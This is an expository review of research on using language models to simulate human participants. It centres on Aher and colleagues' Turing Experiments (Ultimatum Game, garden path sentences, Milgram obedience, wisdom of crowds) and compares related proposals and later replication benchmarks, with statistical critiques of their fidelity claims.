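# Gati Aher's Turing Experiments and the debate over language models as stand-ins for human participants

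## What a Turing Experiment is and what the four tests found

A Turing Experiment is a simulated human-subject study in which a language model plays many participants and researchers compare the results with those of real people. It tests whether a program that predicts text can stand in for a sample of people. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai introduced the term and ran four such experiments in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023). Gati Aher was then at Olin College of Engineering, Rosa Arriaga at Georgia Tech and Adam Kalai at Microsoft Research. They posted the first version online in August 2022 and presented the finished paper as a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2023.

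A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. It writes whole passages by repeatedly drawing a word according to those probabilities and adding it to the text. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the completion. Developers first train a model only to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, and the result is a base model. OpenAI describes base models as "not trained with instruction following" in its documentation for one of them, *davinci-002*. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant. Aher and colleagues call this stage "alignment", a word that has wider meanings elsewhere.

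A base model is trained on a lot of writing about people haggling, obeying, refusing and getting things wrong. If it predicts such writing well, it might also predict what a named person would do next in a psychology experiment.

### Inputs, prompts and the validity rate

The inputs to a Turing Experiment are participant details, such as a name, age or occupation, and experimental conditions that the experimenter varies, such as the size of an offer. The output is a record, which is a text log of one simulated run, including the outcome. Aher and colleagues say the experiment should be "zero-shot", meaning that neither the procedure nor the model's training data should include earlier data from that experiment, because the model might repeat it. They admit that this is hard to enforce when someone else has trained the model on a massive body of text.

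The name "Turing Experiment" refers to the computer (a Turing machine, in theorists' terms) that runs the procedure. It also invites comparison with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine has to convince a judge that it is human. The machine needs to imitate only one person, and its designers can choose someone easy to imitate. One early program did surprisingly well as a 13-year-old troublemaker. Such a success tells a researcher little about which people or kinds of behaviour a system can reproduce. A Turing Experiment simulates a whole sample of people and, instead of using a judge, compares their behaviour with that of real samples.

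In the four experiments, the persona (the description of a person that goes into the prompt) was only a title and a surname. Aher and colleagues took 500 surnames from 2010 US census data, 100 for each of five racial groups, choosing surnames for which at least 90% of bearers belonged to that group. Pairing each surname with "Mr." and "Ms." gave 1,000 names. The definition of a Turing Experiment includes a representative sample, but this one is not representative because it is split equally among the five racial groups and doesn't specify age, income or schooling.

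The program then queries the model in one of two ways. In a free completion the model continues the prompt however it likes. In a k-choice prompt the experimenter fixes k permitted answers and reads off the probability of each. If s is the prompt and c_1 to c_k are the permitted completions, the simulated participant gives answer i with probability

p_i = p(s c_i) / Z, where Z = p(s c_1) + … + p(s c_k).

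Z is the validity rate, the share of the model's probability that falls on answers of the permitted form. (This requires reading p(s c_i) as the probability of c_i given the prompt.) Suppose a model assigns probability 0.57 to "accept", 0.38 to "reject" and 0.05 to everything else. Then Z is 0.95, and the simulated participant accepts with probability 0.57/0.95, or 60%. One query gives the fraction that infinitely many runs would produce, which greatly reduces the sampling needed.

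Models of that period were very sensitive to wording, so a researcher could easily adjust a prompt until it produced the hoped-for result. Aher and colleagues guard against this by rewriting the prompt until Z is close to 1, without looking at the outcomes, and only then running the experiment. This is a good safeguard and easy to apply, but it only controls the form of the answers. In the Ultimatum Game, one of the smaller models, text-curie-001, had a validity rate of 99.4% but rejected nearly every offer, including generous ones.

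### Three replications

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but real responders typically reject unfair ones. Aher and colleagues simulated the responder for 10,000 pairs of names at every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10.

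Only one of the five models, text-davinci-002, responded to the size of the offer as people do. Its simulated responders almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, closely matching published human results. The two smallest models, text-ada-001 and text-babbage-001, accepted almost every offer. With text-davinci-001, about 60% of simulated responders accepted $0. OpenAI has since deprecated text-davinci-002, as *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes, so outsiders have little chance of repeating the runs exactly.

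The players' names also affected the results. At an offer of $2, simulated men accepted 60% of the time when the proposer was a woman, and simulated women accepted 20% of the time when the proposer was a man. Aher and colleagues connect this with a "chivalry" hypothesis from the human literature, but note that human studies of gender in this game have conflicting results. The gap shows that a title changes the output consistently, but it doesn't show that people behave the same way, since a stereotype in the training text would produce the same pattern. The reported p-value, below 10^-16, adds little because running more names would shrink it.

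The authors also found that pairs of names with a high acceptance rate at one low offer had high rates at the other low offers, with correlations above 0.9. They take this as support for using names to simulate different individuals. But much of the correlation could come from the titles (Mr. and Ms.) alone, because the distributions for men answering women and women answering men barely overlap.

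The second experiment used garden path sentences, which are grammatical but lead the reader into a wrong first reading. One example, shortened, is "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", where Anna is dressing herself, not the baby. The test used 24 published sentences and 24 written for the study, each with a control version in which a comma prevents the misreading. Simulated participants judged each sentence grammatical or ungrammatical.

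The model text-davinci-002 judged each of the 24 published garden path sentences ungrammatical more often than its control, and the new sentences showed the same overall tendency. The main text attributes this finding to that model alone, but according to the appendix, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001 also supported it, though more weakly. The human figures measure how often readers kept the wrong interpretation, not how often they judged a sentence ungrammatical, and someone can misunderstand a sentence and still call it grammatical. The comparison can therefore show that the same sentences cause trouble for humans and models, but not that the rates agree.

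The third experiment is based on Stanley Milgram's famous 1963 obedience study, in which an experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. After the 300-volt shock, the actor pounded on the wall and stopped answering. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to 450 volts.

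To simulate this, a program supplies fixed text for each stage, and text-davinci-002 writes what the participant does. The program then prompts the same model twice more to classify whether, in the first sentence it wrote, the participant stopped the experiment and whether the participant gave the shock. After a refusal, the program adds one of four scripted prods, from "please continue" up to "you have no other choice, you must go on". The run ends if the participant still refuses after four prods at the same shock level. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 obeyed to the end.

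A text predictor can produce obedience just by continuing a repeated pattern. By 300 volts the record contains a long string of nearly identical sentences about giving a shock and moving on, and Aher and his colleagues observe that models tend to repeat phrases from the prompt. The refusals are more interesting. Of the 25 simulated stops, 18 followed the 300-volt shock, when the learner starts pounding. Refusals also clustered there in Milgram's laboratory, but less tightly, with 5 of 14. Fisher's exact test gives about p = 0.04 for the difference, though the numbers are small and the comparison was chosen after the fact.

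The classifier sometimes ended a record when the participant had hardly refused. The appendix prints the last sentence of every record that ended early. In one, the participant "looks to the experimenter who nods". In another, the participant tries to give the shock and the experimenter intervenes. The classifier also made the opposite mistake. A Mr. Lopez gives the 405-volt shock and runs out of the room in a panic, but the program continues to 420 volts without him.

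The model's training data surely included accounts of Milgram's study, so Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario. The participant monitors a drowsy driver in a simulator and presses a button to submerge her in water whenever she drives dangerously. Again, 75 of 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end. The matching count is less impressive than it looks, because three of the 25 runs counted as stops end with the participant pressing the submerge button, which is obedience. The scenario also keeps Milgram's structure, with 30 stages, scripted prods and a victim whose behaviour changes after the 20th and 22nd punishments. It therefore tests whether the model was reproducing Milgram's wording, but not whether it had learned the plot.

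### Are 100 names 100 people?

The obedience rates of 75% (75 of 100) and 65% (26 of 40) do not differ significantly on a standard two-proportion z-test. Pooling the groups gives 101 obedient out of 140, which implies a standard error of 8.4 percentage points for the difference. The 10-point gap is 1.19 standard errors, which gives p = 0.23.

That is weak support for the simulation. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 7 points below the human rate to 27 points above it. Because the human sample had only 40 people, any simulated count from 47 to 80 would have passed the same test. The samples also differ in gender, since Milgram's participants were all men and half of the simulated ones have the title "Ms."

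The larger problem is that the test treats the 100 records as independent people. Forty human participants have different upbringings, so the variation among them is some evidence of how another forty might behave. The 100 records all come from one set of model weights and one script, with only the name changed. If the training text exaggerates how often people defy authority, every record has the same bias, and changing one sentence of the script could shift them all together. Running 10,000 names would give a very precise estimate of text-davinci-002's obedience rate under this script, but it wouldn't bring that estimate any closer to the rate among people.

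Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) quantify this problem in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* In their example, 40% of people give a certain answer, but the model gives it 60% of the time. With six or fewer simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With about 18 or more, it has narrowed around the model's 60% and no longer contains the human figure. They propose using similar questions with known human answers to find how many simulated answers one can use before the intervals miss the human figure too often, and using no more than that. For yes-or-no questions, they interpret this limit as an effective human sample size, meaning the number of real people the model is worth. Aher and colleagues did no such calibration, so we don't know how many real people their 100 simulated participants are equivalent to.

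Aher and colleagues gave a related warning in the first version of the paper. They wrote that a model given the name "Ms. Li" draws on many different associations with that name rather than simulating one particular woman. Two runs with the same name may or may not simulate the same person.

### The aluminium answers

The fourth experiment tested the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the median of many guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses are. In Francis Galton's classic example, the median of 787 estimates of an ox's weight was off by less than 1%. Aher and colleagues asked ten general-knowledge questions. Five came from a 2013 study by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues with 52 participants, and five were new. They used 1,500 names this time because they added the title "Mx." They stated in the prompt that the participant could not look anything up and should make a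 best guess.

One question asked for the melting point of aluminium, which is 660 °C. In the table, the median is the middle answer and the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. A range of 0 therefore means at least half of the sample gave the same number.

| Who answered | Median (°C) | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| People | 240 | 532 |
| davinci (base model) | 435 | 887 |
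| text-ada-001 | 163 | 107 |
| text-babbage-001 | 133 | 135 |
| text-curie-001 | 6 | 80 |
| text-davinci-001 | 660 | 0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 660 | 0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 660 | 0 |
| gpt-35-turbo (ChatGPT) | 660 | 0 |
| gpt-4 | 660 | 0 |

Most people do not know this number. Their median guess is off by almost two thirds, and their guesses vary widely. The base model davinci is also wrong, and its guesses vary rather more than people's. From text-davinci-001 onwards, most simulated participants give the exact figure. With text-davinci-003, the majority was exactly right on all ten questions. Aher and colleagues named this the hyper-accuracy distortion, in which simulated participants give correct answers that most real people would not know.

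Apart from accuracy, part of the problem is that the simulated participants' answers varied too little. When asked how many chromosomes a dog has, those simulated with text-davinci-002 gave a median answer of 38, with an interquartile range of 0. The correct answer is 78. The same model produced the three successful replications, yet on seven of the ten questions at least half of its simulated participants gave exactly the same number. Aher's team left the models' natural randomness on, so the sampling settings don't explain the lack of variation.

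Their tentative explanation is post-training. Developers reward models for true answers, and a model trained this way may keep giving them even when asked to write what Ms. Huang would guess. The sequence from davinci through text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 fits this explanation, since each model presumably had more post-training than the one before. The prompt's wording cannot be the whole cause, because davinci gave scattered answers to the same wording.

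But the data could not settle it, because OpenAI had not released the details of these models, and successive releases may have differed in their underlying text and training as well as in post-training. OpenAI had also post-trained the small models text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, yet they put the melting point at 133 and 6 degrees. Post-training can presumably make a model state a fact only if the model has already learned it. A clean test would ask one base model the same questions before and after post-training, with nothing else changed. Later comparisons with real people's answers come closer to that.

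The first version of the paper had a different fourth test, on risk aversion. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants how much they would pay for a chance at a prize. In pilot runs with the best model, over 99% of the answers exactly equalled the expected value, such as 50 for a 50% chance at 100. Many real people would pay less. The researchers suspected that training the model to follow instructions had caused this, so they reworded the prompt to state the expected value and explain that the question was about something else. Most answers were still risk-neutral, and the researchers reported a mixed result.

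That looks like an earlier form of the aluminium problem, because the model calculated correctly where a person would give a preference. It also shows how hard their own rule is to keep, since they changed this prompt after seeing that its outcomes were unlike people's. They disclosed this, and it is difficult to see what else they could have done, but a researcher with no human results to compare against would not have known that anything needed fixing.

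### Stated limits and proposed uses

Aher and colleagues write that the models have "almost certainly" trained on descriptions of these experiments. Memorisation, where a model reproduces a study's result because the study was in its training data, may therefore explain the replications. New materials for three of the experiments partly address this possibility, but there were none for the Ultimatum Game, and the new garden path sentences closely follow the structure of the old ones. However, a model that has seen a study may still fail to reproduce its result. In a control test in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), two models usually identified a classic trust game but failed to reproduce how people play it.

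The simulations are also limited by who wrote the training text. White men are heavily over-represented among Wikipedia's contributors, for example, and a simulation may reflect what such contributors believe about a group instead of how the group behaves. Aher and colleagues suggest testing for this with a case where there is a strong stereotype that a minority is worse at something, but experiments have found no difference. The test would show whether the model reproduces the stereotype or the experimental finding.

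Aher and colleagues discuss ethics briefly. They knew of no law or review-board policy against mistreating simulated agents, and they mention the debate over whether torturing such agents is wrong in itself. Unpleasant simulations can also harm the people who write and read them. They conclude that some Turing Experiments perhaps should not be run, even if the results would be accurate.

Aher and colleagues are also modest about the uses of these simulations. One use is diagnosis, since a developer building a science tutor would want to know that the model simulates pupils who know every melting point. When they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old thinking of a trip to the moon, the child divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and got 3,982 hours. Another use is forming hypotheses where experiments on people would be too costly or dangerous, such as what to say to someone who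 is suicidal, but only if future models are faithful enough. In the paper's first version, they wrote more bluntly that assuming the simulations of the day were predictive would be incorrect and could lead to poor decisions.

Piloting is the least demanding use of the model. A simulated run before an expensive study may help with its design, while real participants still supply the result. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) takes up this approach, using simulated participants to revise an experiment before people answer it. A wrong simulation can still waste money by leading a researcher to a bad design, but the human data can then expose the mistake.

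## The paper beside four other early proposals

Four other proposals to simulate people with language models appeared within a year of the first version of Aher and colleagues' paper. They came from political science, economics, moral psychology and human-computer interaction, and later papers often cite them together. But they simulated different things, and some compared their results with much stronger human evidence.

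### Three levels of fidelity

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which simulated answers can match human ones. Average fidelity means that the mean simulated answer to a question matches the mean human answer. Distributional fidelity means that the simulated answers also vary around their mean by the same amount and in the same shape as human answers. Individual fidelity means that each simulated participant differs from the mean in the same direction, and by the same amount, as the real person it stands for.

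Suppose four people rate a policy from 1 to 7, and two simulations try to reproduce their ratings.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Simulation A | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Simulation B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Simulations A and B both have the right mean. A also has exactly the right spread, but it is off by three points for every person. B has no spread and uses no information about any individual, yet it is off by only 1.5 points on average, so it looks better than A on a simple measure of error. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 tested only average fidelity.

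### Survey answers

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the silicon sample, a set of simulated participants used like a survey sample. For each real respondent in a US survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and had the base model GPT-3 continue it.

The people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so GPT-3's unprompted answers would be skewed. Argyle's team corrected for this by taking the mix of backstories from a representative survey. If V is a vote and B a backstory, then

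P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

The model supplies P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a backstory, and the survey supplies P(B), how common each backstory is. The method works only if the model's P(V | B) is accurate. The team calls this kind of accuracy algorithmic fidelity and defines it as the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in human subgroups.

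They set four criteria. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. Readers should be able to infer the backstory from the answer. The answer should follow naturally from the prompt. The relationships among ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. The team set no numerical thresholds but asked for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. That is reasonable for a new field, but it is unclear what result would count as a failure.

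One study compared lists of four words that humans and GPT-3 wrote to describe Democrats or Republicans. Readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. They guessed the writer's political side correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

Another study simulated presidential votes, using respondents to the American National Election Studies.

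| Election | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Republican vote, survey | Respondents whose vote GPT-3 matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model could not have memorised the 2020 result. Of the three years, 2020 was also the one in which GPT-3 best matched individual respondents, even though its average was furthest from the survey's, so a closer match with individuals does not guarantee a closer average.

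The last column in effect tests individual fidelity on one question, because it pairs each person's vote with the vote simulated from that person's backstory. The correlations were high too, from 0.90 to 0.94. But the backstory included the person's party, so a rule that gave every partisan their own party's candidate would presumably have scored well too. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in every election, but only 53% to 62% of independents who leaned towards neither party, which is not much better than chance.

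In a third study, the prompt contained a respondent's answers to eleven questions and GPT-3 predicted the twelfth. The team then measured how strongly each pair of answers was related, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that the GPT-3 and survey values differed by only 0.026 on average. This is a group-level result, and the team says it did not evaluate whether GPT-3's predictions matched individual respondents' answers in this study.

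Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers in US politics could "confidently" use silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human respondents. They also made the larger claim that researchers could use models with enough algorithmic fidelity "prior to or in the absence of human data", but all their evidence for it came from cases where they had human data.

### Homo silicus

Economists often reason by working out what *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues goals rationally, would do. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) proposed *homo silicus* as a companion. A researcher gives a language model money, information or preferences through its prompt, puts it in a scenario and sees what it chooses. Horton considered this closer to economic theory than to data collection. Like all models, a simulated agent would be wrong, but it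 might still suggest something worth testing.

One of Horton's experiments adapted a question that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler put to people in 1986. In the question, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. In the original survey, 82% of people called this unfair or very unfair. Horton gave the question to text-davinci-003 and varied the new price ($16, $20, $40 or $100), the wording ("raises" or "changes" the price) and the political label of the simulated respondent, from socialist to libertarian.

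At $16 and $20, the simulated moderates and libertarians found the increase acceptable. At $40 none of the simulated groups did, and at $100 the simulated liberals moved from "unfair" to "very unfair". The wording changed only one answer, that of the simulated socialists at $20. The simulated conservatives called every increase unfair, and Horton did not know whether real conservatives would too.

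The simulation correctly found that larger price increases seemed less fair, but it was less accurate about the share of people who objected. About 37% of Americans called themselves moderates in 2021, so weighting the answers by political group would leave at most 63% objecting to the $20 price, compared with 82% in the original study. Horton suggested that inflation since 1986 had made a $20 shovel seem less outrageous. That may be true, but his experiment didn't test it, and researchers can usually find an explanation like this after the fact.

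Horton argued that in much of social science, the direction of an effect matters more than its exact size. A simulation could get every direction right without matching any human average. In games where one player chooses how to divide money, people made different choices, but text-davinci-003 with no stated preferences always chose the option with the largest total payoff. Horton got variety by writing preferences into the prompt. He then calculated that a mixture of about 15% fair, 32% efficient and 52% selfish agents would best fit the human choices, and suggested trying the same mixture on other games. The mixture therefore comes from human data, and the model only has to apply it to the new games.

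He also checked for memorisation by asking the model for the original results of four of these games. It answered 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, when the real figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52% respectively. The model is therefore unlikely to have been reciting those numbers, though it could still have learned the general finding.

All of the experiments together cost about $50. Horton saw that when a version of an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, registering the study in advance would do little to stop researchers from trying many versions and reporting the best one. Registration works partly because each version is usually expensive. He proposed that researchers publish code anyone can rerun with different wording. He also wrote that findings from simulated agents would still need confirmation with people.

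### Moral ratings and a reply

In July 2023, a psychology journal published *Can AI language models replace human participants?* by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues. They had text-davinci-003 rate 464 moral scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios included stealing a parking space and saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.95. The prompt included 16 further scenarios as examples, so the test was not zero-shot in Aher and colleagues' sense.

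A correlation of 0.95 across scenarios shows that the model ordered and spaced them much as people did on average. The average ratings could still differ, because a model that rated every scenario one point more harshly would have the same correlation. The correlation also doesn't measure how much people disagreed about any one scenario. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, a later critique, lists "interpreting alignment as explanation" among the errors in this kind of argument. Here, the correlation doesn't show whether the model's ratings have a basis similar to people's reasons.

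Dillion and colleagues were much more cautious than their title suggests. They called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because these depend heavily on obvious features, such as an intentional act and a vulnerable victim. The model did worse where intuitions compete. Unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers warned that any one model can act as only a single participant, because it tends to reduce many people's judgments to one typical opinion. They proposed using models to develop ideas, try out questions and provide a further check after people have answered.

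In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) replied that none of these uses replaces participants. They said that developing ideas never involved participants, and that a further check requires that people have already taken part. On trying out questions, they argued that a model built to process text well won't have trouble with the questions people misread.

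Harding and colleagues' strongest argument concerns a new scenario that no people have rated. If the model's rating is surprising, people might really judge that way, or the model might have reacted to some irrelevant feature of the prompt, and researchers can only find out which by asking people. An unsurprising rating adds a little confidence. Harding and colleagues accept such small updates but point out that "not all useful evidence is admissible scientific evidence". They add that a model reflects opinion from a fixed past period, while moral views can shift quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s. Better models would still have that problem, though frequent retraining would reduce it.

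The point about misreading is weaker than it looked in 2023. *UnexpectedParrots* collected the reasoning that models wrote before answering as simulated participants, and searched it for different readings of the same question. The problems it found often matched ones that researchers otherwise discovered only through pilots or interviews with people. A question that can be read in several ways is defective whether a person or a model produces the readings, so this use doesn't require the simulated participants to resemble anyone. It still supplements human participants rather than replacing them, and the two sides disagreed less about replacement than their papers' titles suggest. Dillion's team had also written that models would probably never fully replace human participants.

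### Believable characters

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) had a different aim in *Generative Agents*. They put 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville and used ChatGPT to write what each character did and said. Each character began with a one-paragraph description. A program kept a written record of everything each character experienced and retrieved entries according to how recent, important and relevant they were. The model periodically generated broader conclusions from these memories, a step the researchers called reflection. It also wrote a plan for each character's day and revised it as things happened.

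The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, 12 other characters heard about it, and five came. Of the seven who didn't, three said when asked that they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

The team asked the characters questions and had 100 people rank five sets of answers by how believable they were. One set came from the full system, three came from versions with some or all of the memory, reflection and planning removed, and one came from crowd workers who had watched a replay of the character's life and answered in the character's voice. The full system ranked first, and the crowd workers ranked fourth, not significantly different from the version with all three components removed.

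None of the three levels of fidelity applies here, because there was no real Isabella or human town to compare with Smallville. The ranking also shows why believability is a poor substitute for such a comparison, since it measures what onlookers expect a character to say and actual people did badly on it.

Some of the errors resemble those in Aher's work. One character had a neighbour called Adam Smith and said he had written *The Wealth of Nations*. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion, and Park and colleagues suspected that post-training had made the characters too polite and cooperative. They wrote that such agents should "never be a substitute for real human input" in studies and design. Park later led work on agents built from interviews with real people, so each agent could be compared with the person it was based on.

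### Are experiments harder to simulate than surveys?

Aher and colleagues regarded the work of Argyle's team as the closest to their own. The main difference they saw was that Argyle's team predicted survey answers rather than replicating experiments on behaviour. They argued that survey answers may be easier to simulate, because the internet is full of text linking political opinions to demographic groups, whereas people's actions sometimes contradict what they say.

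The voting results fit the first half of this argument, since GPT-3 did well where party predicts the vote and badly where it doesn't. But US politics may be an easy case even among surveys. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a median correlation of −0.03 between simulated and real country averages on the European Social Survey. Adding the country's name to the prompt raised the median to 0.52, with large differences between questions.

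Ahn's team provide a more direct comparison. They rescored predictions from Argyle's third study and found that these explained 10.8% of the variation among individuals, compared with 1.8% for predictions in a collection of social science experiments. Aher's team expected a gap in this direction, but the two sets of predictions came from different models with different information about each person. Argyle's prompts included eleven of the respondent's other survey answers, which could explain much of the gap.

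The second half of the argument, about actions, has a different difficulty, because the simulated participants in the Milgram experiment did not act. A model wrote a sentence in which someone pressed a switch, and that sentence could reflect what people do or what writers imagine they would do. One could test this by asking simulated participants what they would do, running the simulated experiment, and checking whether their predicted and simulated behaviour differ in the way people's predictions and actions do. Aher's team did not do this. Their results show that a model can sometimes reproduce the recorded outcome of a behavioural experiment, which is impressive, but not that it captures the difference between what people say they would do and what they do.

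### A test that can expose distortions

Aher's team also presented the Turing Experiment as a way to evaluate models as well as use them. They call any systematic difference between simulated and human behaviour a distortion, and they count finding one as a result. In the general-knowledge test they reported the spread of answers as well as the median, so they tested fidelity at the distributional level, where the simulation failed. They couldn't test individual fidelity because they used invented names.

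The other teams reported failures too, such as the independent voters and the disloyal coaches. Aher's paper differs in reporting an experiment in which the more capable models did worse. That finding is relevant to two of the other proposals, because Horton and Dillion's team both relied on text-davinci-003, one of the hyper-accurate models. Argyle's team used a base model, which may partly explain why their respondents were varied and Horton's were uniform.

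As a test, though, the method needs an experiment that people have already done. To trust a simulation of a new experiment, a researcher must assume that success on known experiments carries over to new ones, and the paper's three successful replications do not establish that. Aher and colleagues also added some of the emphasis on testing models when they revised the paper. In the abstract of the first version, they proposed "a method" for simulating the responses of different people.

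### How later papers cite it

The early advocates cited the paper's successes. Horton, who called it the paper most closely related to his own, wrote that it "convincingly demonstrates" that GPT-3 can reproduce several experimental results. He cited it under the title of the first version, which did not include the hyper-accuracy finding. Dillion's team cited it for the Ultimatum Game and the Milgram experiment, and used the Milgram result to soften their own warning that models are ill-suited to studying behaviour. Their reference list gives the longer title of the revised paper, so they may have had the chance to see the hyper-accuracy finding, but they did not mention it.

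More sceptical authors also cite Aher's paper for its replications, not just for its failure. Ahn's team, who find that simulations predict individuals poorly, say the paper replicated classic experiments "at the group level", which is accurate and marks the limit of the claim. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated people whose answers reflect knowledge they shouldn't have, a problem very close to hyper-accuracy. Yet it describes Aher's paper as silicon sampling applied to human-subject experiments and, in its survey of silicon sampling, cites it only for the replications.

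*UnexpectedParrots* mentions both the classic effects and the hyper-accuracy distortion, under a heading about optimising models to replace human participants, which Aher's team never proposed. Four of the five papers cite only the replications. The five do not divide into advocates who cite the replications and critics who cite the distortion, though they are too few to establish a pattern.

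## Later replications of experiments and the objections to them

Aher and colleagues simulated four experiments, three of them successfully. Four is too few to show how well a model would simulate another experiment, especially since all four tested well-known findings. Later teams simulated dozens or hundreds of experiments, so they could measure a success rate and identify which kinds of experiment models simulate poorly.

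### Survey experiments and written scenarios

In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples. The original researchers had preregistered all of them, recording their plans before seeing any results. The experiments had 105,165 participants and measured 476 treatment effects, which are differences between the average answers of groups that saw different material, such as two versions of a message. The team had GPT-4 answer as a sample of Americans in each condition, then subtracted one simulated average from the other.

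The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, as well as or better than human forecasters' predictions did. Subtracting one condition's result from another's makes the task easier in one way, because the error cancels out if a model is too favourable to a policy by the same amount in every condition.

The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 with a slightly different archive of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a commentary, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 often ranked treatments correctly but estimated their effects at about twice the real size. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the correlation, so this error doesn't show up in it. The correlation also pools effects from many experiments, so part of it may come from distinguishing experiments with large effects from those with small ones. A researcher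 choosing among ten messages needs the right order within one experiment. The final version came closer to testing that with 15 megastudies, large studies that compare many treatments at once. The correlations there were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 to replicate 156 psychology and management experiments in which people read a scenario and respond to it. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects, where one factor changes the response, but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Success rates were lower for studies of race, gender and ethics. The simulated effects were about two to three times as large as those in people.

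The most worrying result is that the models produced a statistically significant effect in 68% to 83% of the experiments in which people had shown none. Suppose half of 100 planned experiments have a real effect. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, simulation would give a significant result for about 38 of the 50 with an effect and about 38 of the 50 without. The researcher could then learn almost nothing from significance alone about whether an effect exists, although the direction of the simulated effect could still help.

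Cui and colleagues offer a more favorable explanation, that simulated data contain less noise and may reveal effects the human studies missed. Some of the original null results probably did miss real effects. But trivial differences would also become statistically significant if simulated participants varied too little, and only a larger human study could show which had happened.

Other collections of experiments give similar success rates. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes an attempt to replicate 133 effects from media psychology and communication, using more than 19,000 personas run on Claude 3.5. It reproduced 76% of main effects but 68% of all effects, so interaction effects must again have replicated less often. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reached about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments. *Predicting Effects, Missing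 Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments from operations management. The largest Qwen model replicated seven, and one of the smallest replicated three. Nearly every model failed to replicate at least one experiment, most often a study of how waiting time affects what people buy.

### The classic games on newer models

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 human studies and ran them on ten recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. Their paper, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, presents the HumanStudy-Bench platform. One of the 12 studies found that people offer more in the Ultimatum Game than in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. That study tests how proposers behave, whereas Aher's team simulated responders.

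Liu and colleagues also changed how to score a simulation. Counting significant results depends heavily on sample size and treats a near miss as a failure. Their Probability Alignment Score uses the strength of the evidence instead. For a yes-or-no hypothesis, let h be the probability that it is true given the human data, and a the same probability given the simulated data. The score is the probability that the two agree:

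PAS = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a).

If h is 0.95, the score is 0.86 when a is 0.90 and 0.14 when a is 0.10. If the simulated data favour neither answer (a = 0.5), the score is 0.5 regardless of the human data. For effects with a direction, the team adds a third possibility so that strong evidence for opposite effects counts as disagreement.

A separate Effect Consistency Score compares effect sizes. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the simulated effects are no closer to the human ones than unrelated numbers would be. A simulation that doubled every human effect would have a perfect correlation but an unweighted consistency score of at most 0.8.

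The team tried four ways of describing the participant to each model, from no description to a full backstory. Across all 40 combinations, overall probability alignment ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, and effect consistency never exceeded 0.30. On the four studies of strategic games, including the ultimatum comparison, alignment ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. These results are much less encouraging than the correlation of 0.85, but the experiments are different and many of the models are small and cheap. Stronger models may do better.

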